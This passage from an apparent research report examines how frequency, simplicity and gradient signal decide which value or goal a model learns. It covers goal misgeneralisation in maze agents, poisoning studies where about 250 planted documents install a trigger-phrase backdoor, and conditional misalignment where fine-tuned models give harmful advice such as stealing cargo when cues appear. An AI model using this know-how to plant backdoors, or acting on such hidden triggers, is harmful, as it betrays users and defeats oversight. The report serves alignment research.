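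Such complete neglect may occur only with clean, artificial features. Scimeca and colleagues found weaker preferences on face photographs than on drawings, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other as predictivity changed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used partly synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there, and they give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity can matter even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even in balanced data when one group of examples is more complex for the model than another. On this evidence, showing an AI two values equally often would not give them an equal chance of being learned.

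### What the kernel account explains

Why should a larger feature win if it carries no extra information? Hermann and colleagues answer with the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, which makes learning simple enough to analyse. They compare how sensitive the network's output is to the availability of each feature. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the difference between them has the same sign as

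$$\alpha_1^2\mu_1^2-\alpha_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The network therefore relies more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and class distance, so extra amplification can make up for lower predictivity. To match a core feature with predictivity 0.9, a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification, and one with predictivity 0.6 needs about five times as much.

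These thresholds give the direction of the effect but not its size. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, which suggests that the effect is very weak near the threshold. The researchers used ratios of 64 and 32 to demonstrate how the bias depends on depth and activation function.

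*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) extends the account to features that dominate because most training examples share them. A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs that the network learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. After training for time $t$ at learning rate $r$, the unlearned fraction of pattern $i$ is $e^{-r\lambda_i t}$.

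Lim and colleagues apply this to a linear network and data that fall into clusters. Let cluster $k$ hold a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, let $m_k$ be the distance of its centre from zero, and let $v$ be the average spread within clusters, measured as a variance. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue of the matching pattern and the size of its weight in the finished network are

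$$\lambda_k=v+\pi_k m_k^2,\qquad |w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{v+\pi_k m_k^2}$$

Learning speed and final weight both grow with the cluster's share of the examples, so the common pattern has an advantage in each. But these advantages are separate effects, and in this simple case they can move in opposite directions as the spread changes. Suppose two clusters hold 95 and 5 percent of the examples, both with $m_k=1$. With a spread of 0.01, the network learns the common pattern 16 times as fast but gives it only 1.2 times the weight in the end. With a spread of 0.1, the speed advantage drops to 7 times and the final weight ratio rises to 2.7.

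This result can be reconciled with the claim that linear networks are unbiased, because Hermann and colleagues varied the size of a feature that was present in every example, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples a cluster contains. Lim and colleagues also note that a cluster's share of the examples would stop affecting the final weights if the data had almost no spread, as Hermann and colleagues assumed in their proof. Because this share is a frequency in the sense used for values, this analysis implies that frequency can itself make a feature more available. The imbalance can also persist under a penalty on large outputs, a proposed remedy for gradient starvation, in which an easy feature uses up the training signal needed to learn others.

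Lim and colleagues propose a way to measure availability outside synthetic data. They label every example by the feature and calculate how closely those labels match the kernel's fastest-learning patterns. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven, so the measure could serve as a manipulation check. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs, the shortcut scored higher than the correct label. But the researchers had identified those shortcuts from the network's test predictions, so the score matched a preference they already knew about, which doesn't show that it can predict one. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

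### Does random batching protect the harder feature?

Kernel theory treats the network's features as fixed, but a real network's features change during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes that change with a model borrowed from biology. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to push the network's weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut. The player's payoff is the drop in the network's error on that example after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population of examples, and a few examples switch strategies at random.

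Under their assumptions, the population settles on the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set, and on the core feature if each update uses a small random batch. These assumptions are strong, because the network must already contain separate subnetworks for the two features, and the two strategies must push in perpendicular directions with equal force.

Li and colleagues check the theory on handwritten digits from 0 to 9, labelled by whether the digit is below five, with 90 percent of the examples in each class sharing a colour. The networks learned colour quickly and the digit later. The researchers' explanation is that colour accounts for 25 percent of the differences between pictures, while whether the digit is below five accounts for 17 percent. The real gap must be wider, because the two groups of digits also differ in colour, which alone would produce about 16 of those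 17 points.

Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias in these experiments, and random noise in the pictures increased it. Ordinary test accuracy differed little, at 98.06 percent with batches of 128 and 97.10 percent with the full set. A network that sorted by colour alone would have scored about 90 percent, so both networks had mostly learned the digits. Small batches don't always prevent shortcut bias, since Hermann and colleagues found it with batches of 64. Experiments on values should hold batch size and input noise constant, because a change in either could look like an effect of simplicity.

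### From features to values

These methods only partly carry over to experiments on values. In the earlier example of an assistant that might learn to be honest or to please, honesty corresponds to the core feature and pleasing to the shortcut.

| In the classifier studies | In an experiment on values | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Core and shortcut features | Intended and rival values | A feature is a property of an input, and a value is a pattern across choices |
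| Predictivity | How often following the value leads to the rewarded or imitated act | Reward can be wrong or missing |
| Amplification | How prominently the situation shows what the value recommends | More prominent cues also change the text that the model reads |
| Nesting | How much a model must work out to apply the value | A pre-trained model may already represent the answer |
| Cluster share | Frequency | One example can bear on several values at once |
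| Probes where the features disagree | Conflict test | A model can refuse or choose a third option |
| Optimal classifier | The mix of values that would earn the most reward | Outside synthetic tasks, nobody knows the true distribution |
| No counterpart | Observability | Every training example in the classifier studies comes with a label |

The hardest mismatch to fix is that values are not input features. The generator can make a feature more prominent by multiplying a number, but honesty isn't a number in the user's question. An honest model has to compare a possible answer with what it represents as true, and it can do that for questions about cakes, battles or medicine that share no words. A researcher can make a cue for honesty more prominent, for example by adding a line that asks for accuracy, but a model that responds to the line may have learned only to obey it. The conflict test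 would therefore have to include cases without the cue.

Language models also arrive pretrained, whereas the small networks in these studies mostly started from random weights. Hermann and colleagues did test one network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze it and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. Changes to the background still affected its answers, but pretraining altered the size of the effect in a way the researchers describe as beneficial. Hermann and Lampinen's check on untrained networks suggests a way to account for pretraining in a language model, which is to measure how easily a decoder can read each value from the model just before fine-tuning. Studies of language models call this extractability. An ordering measured in random networks may not predict it.

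A label gives the correct answer whatever the network does, while a reward only scores the answer the assistant gave. If the assistant never tries a tactful but honest reply, training can't reward one, so the predictivity of honesty depends partly on the assistant's own behaviour. A rater who can't see that an answer is false may also score it highly. This lowers the predictivity of honesty and raises that of pleasing, even though the experimenter meant to change only what the rater could see. An experiment on observability would therefore have to report how often each value earned reward, so that readers can tell an effect of hidden violations from an ordinary change in predictivity.

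## How often must a value be shown?

How often a value is shown can mean the number of training examples that show it, the number in which it conflicts with another value, or the share in which it conflicts. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 honest answers, of which 9,950 also please the user. Honesty is present in all 10,000 and conflicts with pleasing the user in 50, or 0.5 percent. If the company adds another 10,000 answers that are both honest and pleasing, the number of honest answers doubles and the share of conflicts falls to 0.25 percent, but the number of conflicts stays at 50.

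When two values both fit every training example, the examples can't show which one is intended. Shah and colleagues give a small example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked examples in which a computer asks for each unknown in a sum and then gives the result. All ten sums had exactly two unknowns, so the examples fit both the intended rule, to ask only for what is missing, and a rival rule, to ask at least one question before answering. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but when a sum had none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" More examples with two unknowns would have given it no more reason to prefer the intended rule.

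That leaves the share of disagreements and their number. The Bayesian formula in the first part of this report implies that the number matters far more, but a theorem about reinforcement learning is stated in terms of the share.

### How a rival goal survives training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a rival goal in place if disambiguating cases are rare enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such cases in training. Scale the return, which is the total reward an agent collects in one case, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Now consider an agent that always pursues the rival goal. Where the two goals agree, it loses nothing. In a disambiguating case it can lose at most 1. Its average shortfall over the whole of training is therefore

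$$V^*-V_r=\alpha\,(D^*-D_r)\le\alpha$$

Here $V^*$ is the best possible average return and $V_r$ is the average return of the agent with the rival goal. $D^*$ and $D_r$ are the same two averages over the disambiguating cases alone.

Training rarely finds the best possible agent. If it can end with any agent whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can end with one that has the rival goal whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. Suppose the best possible average is 0.90, one case in a hundred disambiguates ($\alpha=0.01$), and training stops within 0.02 of the best ($\varepsilon=0.02$). An agent with the rival goal earns at least 0.89, and training can end with any agent that earns at least 0.88. The same agent may do badly after training. If 90 percent of the new cases disambiguate and the agent loses more than half a point on each, its average falls more than 0.45 short of the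 best.

The theorem shows only that the rival goal can survive. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, so the result doesn't predict which of the acceptable agents training will find. A share above $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee safety either. The equation multiplies the share by the average loss from a disagreement, so if each disagreement loses only 0.1 points, the rival goal remains acceptable at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 up to a share of 20 percent. An agent may also keep the rival goal in only some situations. With a share of 5 percent and the same $\varepsilon$, it could follow the rival goal in two fifths of the disambiguating cases, even if it lost a full point each time.

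### Thresholds in three mazes

To test how often a value must be shown, the researchers built three games in which a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The first is the game already described, in which the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the game ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The third rewards the mouse for opening chests, and opening a chest uses up a key. Most training mazes in that game have three keys and ten chests, so an agent that collects every key does almost as well as one that pursues chests. The disambiguating mazes have ten keys and three chests, so the key-collecting agent wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

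The researchers tested the trained agents on 256 disambiguating mazes. Ordinary training draws mazes at random from a fixed pool. Agents trained this way pursued the rival goal unless disambiguating mazes made up at least about 10 percent of the pool in the corner game and the keys-and-chests game, or about 1 percent in the dish game.

These shares amount to many mazes. In the two cheese games, training ran for 200 million steps, with a new batch of mazes every 32,768 steps. If each batch held 256 mazes, one for each parallel copy of the game, an agent met about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1 percent, about 16,000 of them had the cheese away from the corner, yet agents in the corner game still headed for the corner. Slightly fewer could distinguish the two goals, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7 percent of those 16,000.

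The thresholds also depend on how the game presents its objects. The agent receives each maze as a stack of grids. To make the dish more tempting, the researchers drew it in six of these grids and the cheese in only one. When they drew the dish only once, ordinary training worked fairly well even with small shares. More copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. This is the same amplification as in the shortcut studies, but applied to a goal, so the 1 percent figure applies to a dish drawn six times.

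How much the agent loses from each disagreement seems to matter too, as the equation implies. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region. Even a small region puts the cheese away from the exact corner in many mazes, yet the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent heading for the corner loses little time if the cheese is two squares away.

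Agents switched from one goal to the other gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with more disambiguating mazes found the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in certain places. The maps of these results show only one seed per condition, so the particular places where an agent failed may be due to chance.

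### Choosing the mazes that expose the agent

A designer who can't collect more disambiguating cases can try to use the existing ones more often, as the adversary described earlier does. It looks for mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in that maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary can find disambiguating mazes even if nobody has specified the rival goal.

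Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several methods, including prioritised level replay, which keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. It repeatedly draws new mazes from the pool, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on mazes from the store. Another method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the mazes it trains on, for example by moving walls. In theory, if a program always found the worst possible mix of mazes, an agent that came within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret would lose at most $\varepsilon$ on any other mix, however rare the disambiguating mazes were in the pool.

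In the corner game, every version of these methods worked at a share of 1 percent, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each maze, working in all three games at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. At that lowest share, by the same arithmetic as before, the pool would have supplied only about 16 disambiguating mazes in a whole run of a cheese game, so ACCEL must have relied heavily on copies. With no disambiguating mazes in the pool, it succeeded only when the researchers also let it create them, for instance by moving the cheese.

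Outside a simple game, nobody knows the best possible return. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in the same maze. This worked poorly in the keys and chests game, where ACCEL with the estimated return did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom gets a high return by luck in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate understates its regret. All these methods also depend on the reward being correct in the rare cases they select.

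### The coin and the monsters

In the coin game described earlier, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, and agents then ran past it far less often. Larger shares helped more. The 2 percent isn't directly comparable to the 10 percent in the corner game, which marks roughly where misgeneralisation stopped. Two percent was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might also have brought a large improvement.

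They also compared their agents with an imaginary agent that can't see the coin and only hits it by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this imaginary agent would. These agents had apparently learned a weak attraction to the coin, even though no training level separated the coin from the end.

In another game, Shah and colleagues show that a disambiguating case can be just part of an episode. Their agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. It should collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples.

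The short episodes did let agents distinguish the two goals, since they got points for eating apples and never for picking up shields. But always preferring shields lost the agents few points in 25 steps. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps met many more moments without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. Counting episodes would have missed this difference, because the useful cases were moments within them. The longer episodes also changed more than one thing, so the experiment supports the importance of rare cases but doesn't measure how many are enough.

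### How pretraining lowers the number

Pretrained language models can need far fewer disambiguating cases than the mice did. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. In most of the training sentences, a surface rule (such as whether the sentence contains the word "the") gave the same answer as a linguistic rule (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing"). The surface rules are rivals in the same sense as the corner or the dish, although a rule for sorting sentences only loosely resembles a value.

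The researchers paired four linguistic rules with five surface rules to make 20 tasks. For each task, they trained models on data in which 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the sentences were disambiguating, always labelled by the linguistic rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 0, 10, 30 or 100. They also varied how much text the models had been pretrained on, from 1 million words to the roughly 30 billion used for the published RoBERTa.

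| Words read in pretraining | Share at which models switched to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully switched, even at 1 percent |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3 and 1 percent |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1 and 0.3 percent |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0 percent |

In one task, the linguistic rule was whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, and the surface rule was whether it is in title case. The published RoBERTa needed 10 disambiguating sentences to adopt the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences.

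Warstadt and colleagues first checked whether each model could learn each rule alone, and left out those that couldn't. Most models passed, including many trained on little text. Training on more text mainly changed whether the models used the linguistic rule when an easier one also worked. For values, this suggests that a model may already be able to recognise honesty but still need examples before it acts honestly.

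The researchers also used smaller networks for the smaller collections of text, so network size may explain part of the difference. The results depended on which rules were paired, too. Most models followed the linguistic rule rather than sentence length even without disambiguating sentences, but getting them to follow it rather than title case was much harder. Every training set had the same size, so the share and the number of disambiguating sentences rose together, and the experiment can't show which one made the models switch.

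### Share or number?

To separate the two, a researcher must change the amount of other training data while keeping the number of disambiguating cases fixed, or the reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something close to this in the dish game by training for longer, which increased the number of disambiguating mazes while their share stayed the same. At a share of one in a thousand, ordinary training had failed after 200 million steps, but the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued to 1,500 million steps.

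This fits the theorem, because longer training should bring the agent closer to the best possible return and so reduce $\varepsilon$. It also fits the idea that the number of disambiguating mazes matters, rather than their share. By the arithmetic used above, the agents had met about 1,600 of these mazes after 200 million steps and about 12,000 by the end, which is close to the 16,000 that had been enough at a share of one in a hundred. The researchers report that longer training had diminishing returns at smaller shares. But at one in ten thousand, even the longest run supplied only about 1,200 disambiguating mazes, fewer than the 1,600 that had already proved too few. The experiment, which used three seeds per condition, therefore leaves open whether some shares are too small for any number of disambiguating mazes to be enough.

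The clearest evidence on how many examples are needed comes from security research. An attacker can plant documents in a model's training data so that a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so each planted document made up a far smaller share of their training data.

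Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Because the larger models were also trained on more text, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. The number of planted documents again determined whether the attack worked. They trained 72 models in all, with three seeds for each of 24 combinations of settings.

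The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

For every planted example, the researchers included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Planted examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, and the additional examples were unrelated to them. The result shows that unrelated data barely weaken a lesson, but not what would happen if the additional examples also rewarded a rival value, as answers that are both honest and pleasing do. An attacker's trigger is also easier to learn than a value in one respect, because the ordinary text never shows a different response to it.

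Souly and colleagues also found two limits to the rule. When they packed many planted examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model has to learn over several successive weight updates. If so, the number of updates, or the total gradient signal, would be a better measure than the number of examples. And when training continued on ordinary text alone, one backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly faded, so a number of examples that is enough when the last one appears may be too few by the end of training.

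### When good examples only narrow the bad behaviour

Can a developer fix a bad lesson by adding many good examples? The question matters because of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in many other situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

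Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used recipes to test dilution. They wrote 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous. They tested the models with eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

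The models gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions at any mixture, but they sometimes gave harmful answers to the sea versions. After training with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4.3 percent of requests for ways to make quick money in the maritime industry, and to 8.7 percent of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model might suggest freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but might suggest stealing cargo from ships if the question mentioned the maritime industry.

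This is partly because safe examples can be present in the training data without conflicting with a harmful rule. The safe recipes conflict with the rule "harm the user", so they count against it. But none of them contains fish, so they are all consistent with the rule "harm the user when the sea comes up". Even a mixture with only 20 percent poisonous recipes has no case that separates this second rule from "be harmless except in fish recipes".

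The researchers found the same problem when they mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat. They asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as Python code, a format that resembled the bad examples.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Harmful answers without the code format | Harmful answers with the code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
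| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20 to 90 percent hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers. Even at 5 percent, the model gave some harmful answers when the format resembled the training data. The effect also differed between questions. When the researchers offered to grant the model one wish, the rate could fall as the share of insecure code rose. They trained six models each at shares of 20, 50 and 90 percent, and the difference between the highest and lowest rates was larger than chance would explain. An experiment on frequency should therefore report results for each question and not assume that a larger share always has a larger effect.

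Adding the good examples afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful chats. Models could then pass the standard tests but still give harmful answers when a question contained cues from the code.

*ContextLift* (2026) repeats part of this work on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. With 1,200 poisonous fish recipes among 4,800 safe ones, the model gave harmful answers to 5.4 percent of ordinary questions, so dilution confined the behaviour less completely than in GPT-4o. The rate rose to 17.8 percent with a mention of the sea and to 25.3 percent with a sentence about cooking, so the model had apparently tied the behaviour to recipes at least as much as to fish. The insecure code had no clear effect in this model even without dilution, so that result is little evidence about mixing.

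The same study tested two ways of adding harmless examples. General examples reduced the rate to 1.8 percent with the mention of the sea, but left much of the problem in place with the cooking sentence, where the rate was still 10.0 percent. Harmless examples that included contexts from the fine-tuning data reduced the rate to 1.7 percent for the sea and 2.9 percent for cooking. Neither method removed the original lesson, and the model still gave harmful answers to about 70 percent of requests for new fish recipes.

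## Is it frequency or total gradient signal that matters?

The batch result in the poisoning experiments suggested that the number of examples may matter less than their total gradient signal. This is the push that training gives the network's weights towards a value, summed over examples and steps. Frequent values usually get more of it, but the push from each example also depends on how much the model still gets wrong.

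### The push from one example

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. Its margin $m$ is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and the logistic function $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin into the probability of a right answer. Training reduces the logistic loss, $L=c\log(1+e^{-m})$. The loss weight $c$ is a number, normally 1, by which an experimenter can make an example count for more or less. If a feature of size $x$ adds $wx$ to the margin, gradient descent pushes the network's weight $w$ in proportion to

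$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=c\,\sigma(-m)\,x$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability of the wrong answer, or the remaining error. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.018 when the margin is 4, so an example the model already gets confidently right gives almost no push. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, derive nearly the same expression for a linear model that chooses among many words. In their model, the average push towards a word is roughly its share of the data times the remaining error times the average feature.

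Suppose value A appears in 90 percent of the examples and value B in the other 10 percent, with equal feature sizes and loss weights. The error on both starts at 0.5, so A's gradient signal is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, nine times B's 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Once A's margin reaches 4, its error is 0.018 and its signal is only 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.016. If B's error is still 0.5, its signal is still 0.05, about three times A's.

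That reversal requires A to have a head start, for example because an earlier stage of training taught it. If both values start from zero and training moves in very small steps, the margin of a value with share $\pi$ after time $t$ satisfies

$$m+e^{m}=1+\pi t$$

When A's margin reaches 4, B's is 1.7, and the two pushes are almost equal, at 0.016 and 0.015. The pushes stay close from then on, and B's margin remains about 2.2 behind A's. B needs nine times as much training as A to reach any given margin. The share enters the formula only through $\pi t$, which is proportional to the number of examples of that value the model has seen. In this simple model, as in the Bayesian formula, the number of examples therefore matters more than the share.

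### Gradient starvation

The calculation is different when one example shows both values, because they then share a single error. Suppose an assistant has learned to please, and this alone gives it a margin of 4. An answer that is both honest and pleasing then pushes it towards honesty by only 0.018, compared with 0.5 at the start. If the right answer is honest but displeasing, the margin is −4, the error is 0.982, and the push towards honesty is 55 times as large. This may partly explain why a few examples where the two values conflict can change a model.

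Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect gradient starvation. In their analysis, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain another. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is a perfect clue. Suppose training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under their assumptions, the network's confidence in an example that shows only the rarer feature is then at most

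$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\lambda}}$$

If the rarer feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training stops at 99 percent confidence, that feature alone can produce at most 61 percent confidence. Continuing to 99.99 percent raises this limit to only 72 percent, because the common feature has already removed most of the error that the network could have used to learn the rare one.

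They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2 percent of the originals. They attributed this to brightness being the most frequent feature. Brightness is also very simple for a network to detect, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

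Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network whose weights barely move during training. They give the example of a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks each best move. Once the network follows the arrows, it makes no errors on the book, so it has no errors left to learn chess from.

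Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability. The objection applies to one of the main demonstrations, in which networks classified coloured digits. Colour matched the training label 80 or 90 percent of the time, while the digit's shape could predict it at most 75 percent of the time because a quarter of the labels were wrong. A network that preferred colour was therefore partly following the more predictive feature.

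Another experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues comes closer to changing the gradient signal without changing frequency. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 40 percent. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the error from vanishing once the network has learned an easy feature, raised this to 83 percent with the same training pictures. Average accuracy fell by about three points. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so part of the gain may come from treating the classes differently.

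### Designs that separate the two

An experimenter can separate frequency from total gradient signal by changing the number of examples and their loss weight independently. For example, a fine-tuning set could contain some answers in which honesty conflicts with pleasing the user, while the rest of the set stays the same.

| Conflict answers | Loss weight of each | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|
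| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

If only the number of answers matters, the two groups with 100 answers should end up equally honest. If only the initial signal matters, the groups with the same product should be equally honest. A thousand different answers also offer more variety than a hundred, so the experiment needs another group that sees the same 100 answers ten times each.

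Response length provides another test. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token adds to the loss. If the program sums the loss, a 200-token answer pushes about four times as hard as a 50-token answer with the same error per token. If the program first averages within each answer, this advantage disappears. The extra tokens also may not concern the value being trained. For example, a polite closing sentence that the model already predicts well adds length but almost no push towards honesty. The experimenter should therefore add up the error over only the tokens that make the answer honest or dishonest, and report how the program averages the loss.

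These designs fix the signal only at the start. An answer with ten times the loss weight pushes ten times as hard on the first step, but its error then falls faster and its later pushes shrink. To know the total, an experimenter has to record it during training. Even then, in the simple model above, the total push times the step size equals the change in the network's weight, so it necessarily matches what the model learned. Signal explains the result only if a measurement made before or early in training predicts which value wins a later conflict test.

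### Loss weights lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) varied the loss weight while keeping the number of examples fixed. They trained networks on 5,000 pictures each of cats and dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, networks favored the heavier class. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of test pictures classified as dogs. Networks with different loss weights agreed on 82 percent of test pictures, and networks that differed only in random seed agreed on 78 percent. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 82 percent compares majority votes of nine seeds, which removes some of the noise.

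The formula for the margin may explain why the effect fades. Multiplying the loss weight by 256 is equivalent to multiplying $\pi$ by 256, which eventually adds only about 5.5 to the margin. The margin keeps growing, so this addition matters less and less. Similarly, theory for linear networks shows that when a model can fit every training example, the boundary it approaches depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that in linear models the weights still affect how fast training approaches that boundary. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large network weights preserved some of the effect, probably because it stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve it.

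Byrd and Lipton also removed some pictures of one class and reduced the other class's loss weight by the same factor, which kept the balance between the classes' weighted totals (number of pictures times loss weight) unchanged. After long training, the networks still assigned more test pictures to the class with more examples, so the number of different examples mattered rather than the weighted total.

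Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases and found that, with the most extreme loss weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically fine-tune for only three or four epochs on this task. Loss weight could therefore matter a great deal after three epochs of fine-tuning an assistant but hardly matter after a hundred, so a study of gradient signal should test several checkpoints.

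A similar contrast appears in work on preventing shortcuts. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compares giving rare groups more weight in the loss with discarding examples from common groups, using networks large enough to fit every training example. As the networks grew, error on the worst group rose with extra weight but fell with discarding. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends extra weight only for smaller models, where it makes better use of the data. For an assistant, this suggests removing some of the answers where honesty and pleasing the user agree, instead of giving more weight to those where they conflict. Neither study tested values, though.

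### The same average push in fewer, larger steps

Giving an example six times the weight adds the same amount to the average gradient as drawing it six times as often. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show why the two methods can still produce different training results. Because most training draws examples at random, a rare, heavily weighted example contributes nothing on most steps and then causes one large update, while an example drawn more often causes many small ones.

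In their simplest case, the loss has two low points, one for each of two groups. The better one belongs to a group that should count for 60 percent but supplies only 10 percent of the data. Correcting this by weight multiplies each of its examples by 6 and each of the others by 0.44. A low point is stable if random steps near it don't, on average, carry the model further away. For the better low point, when the correction is by weight, this requires

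$$(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2 f(1-f)\left(\frac{a}{f}\right)^2\le 1$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $a$ is the share the group should have and $f$ is the share it has in the data. With $\eta=0.5$, $a=0.6$ and $f=0.1$, the left side is 1.30, so the model drifts away from the better solution. Drawing the rare group more often brings the figure down to 0.55, and the model stays. The worse low point is stable under both methods.

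This example has only one adjustable number, and smaller steps reduce the difference. But An and colleagues found the same advantage for resampling in classification, regression and reinforcement learning experiments. So in the table of designs, 100 answers with weight 10 and 1,000 answers with weight 1 start with the same average signal but different noise. If they produce different values, noise could be the cause rather than frequency. Large batches would reduce this problem because each step would average over many examples.

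### Adam and rare examples

All the calculations so far use plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. A weight with small but consistent gradients can therefore change almost as fast as one with large gradients.

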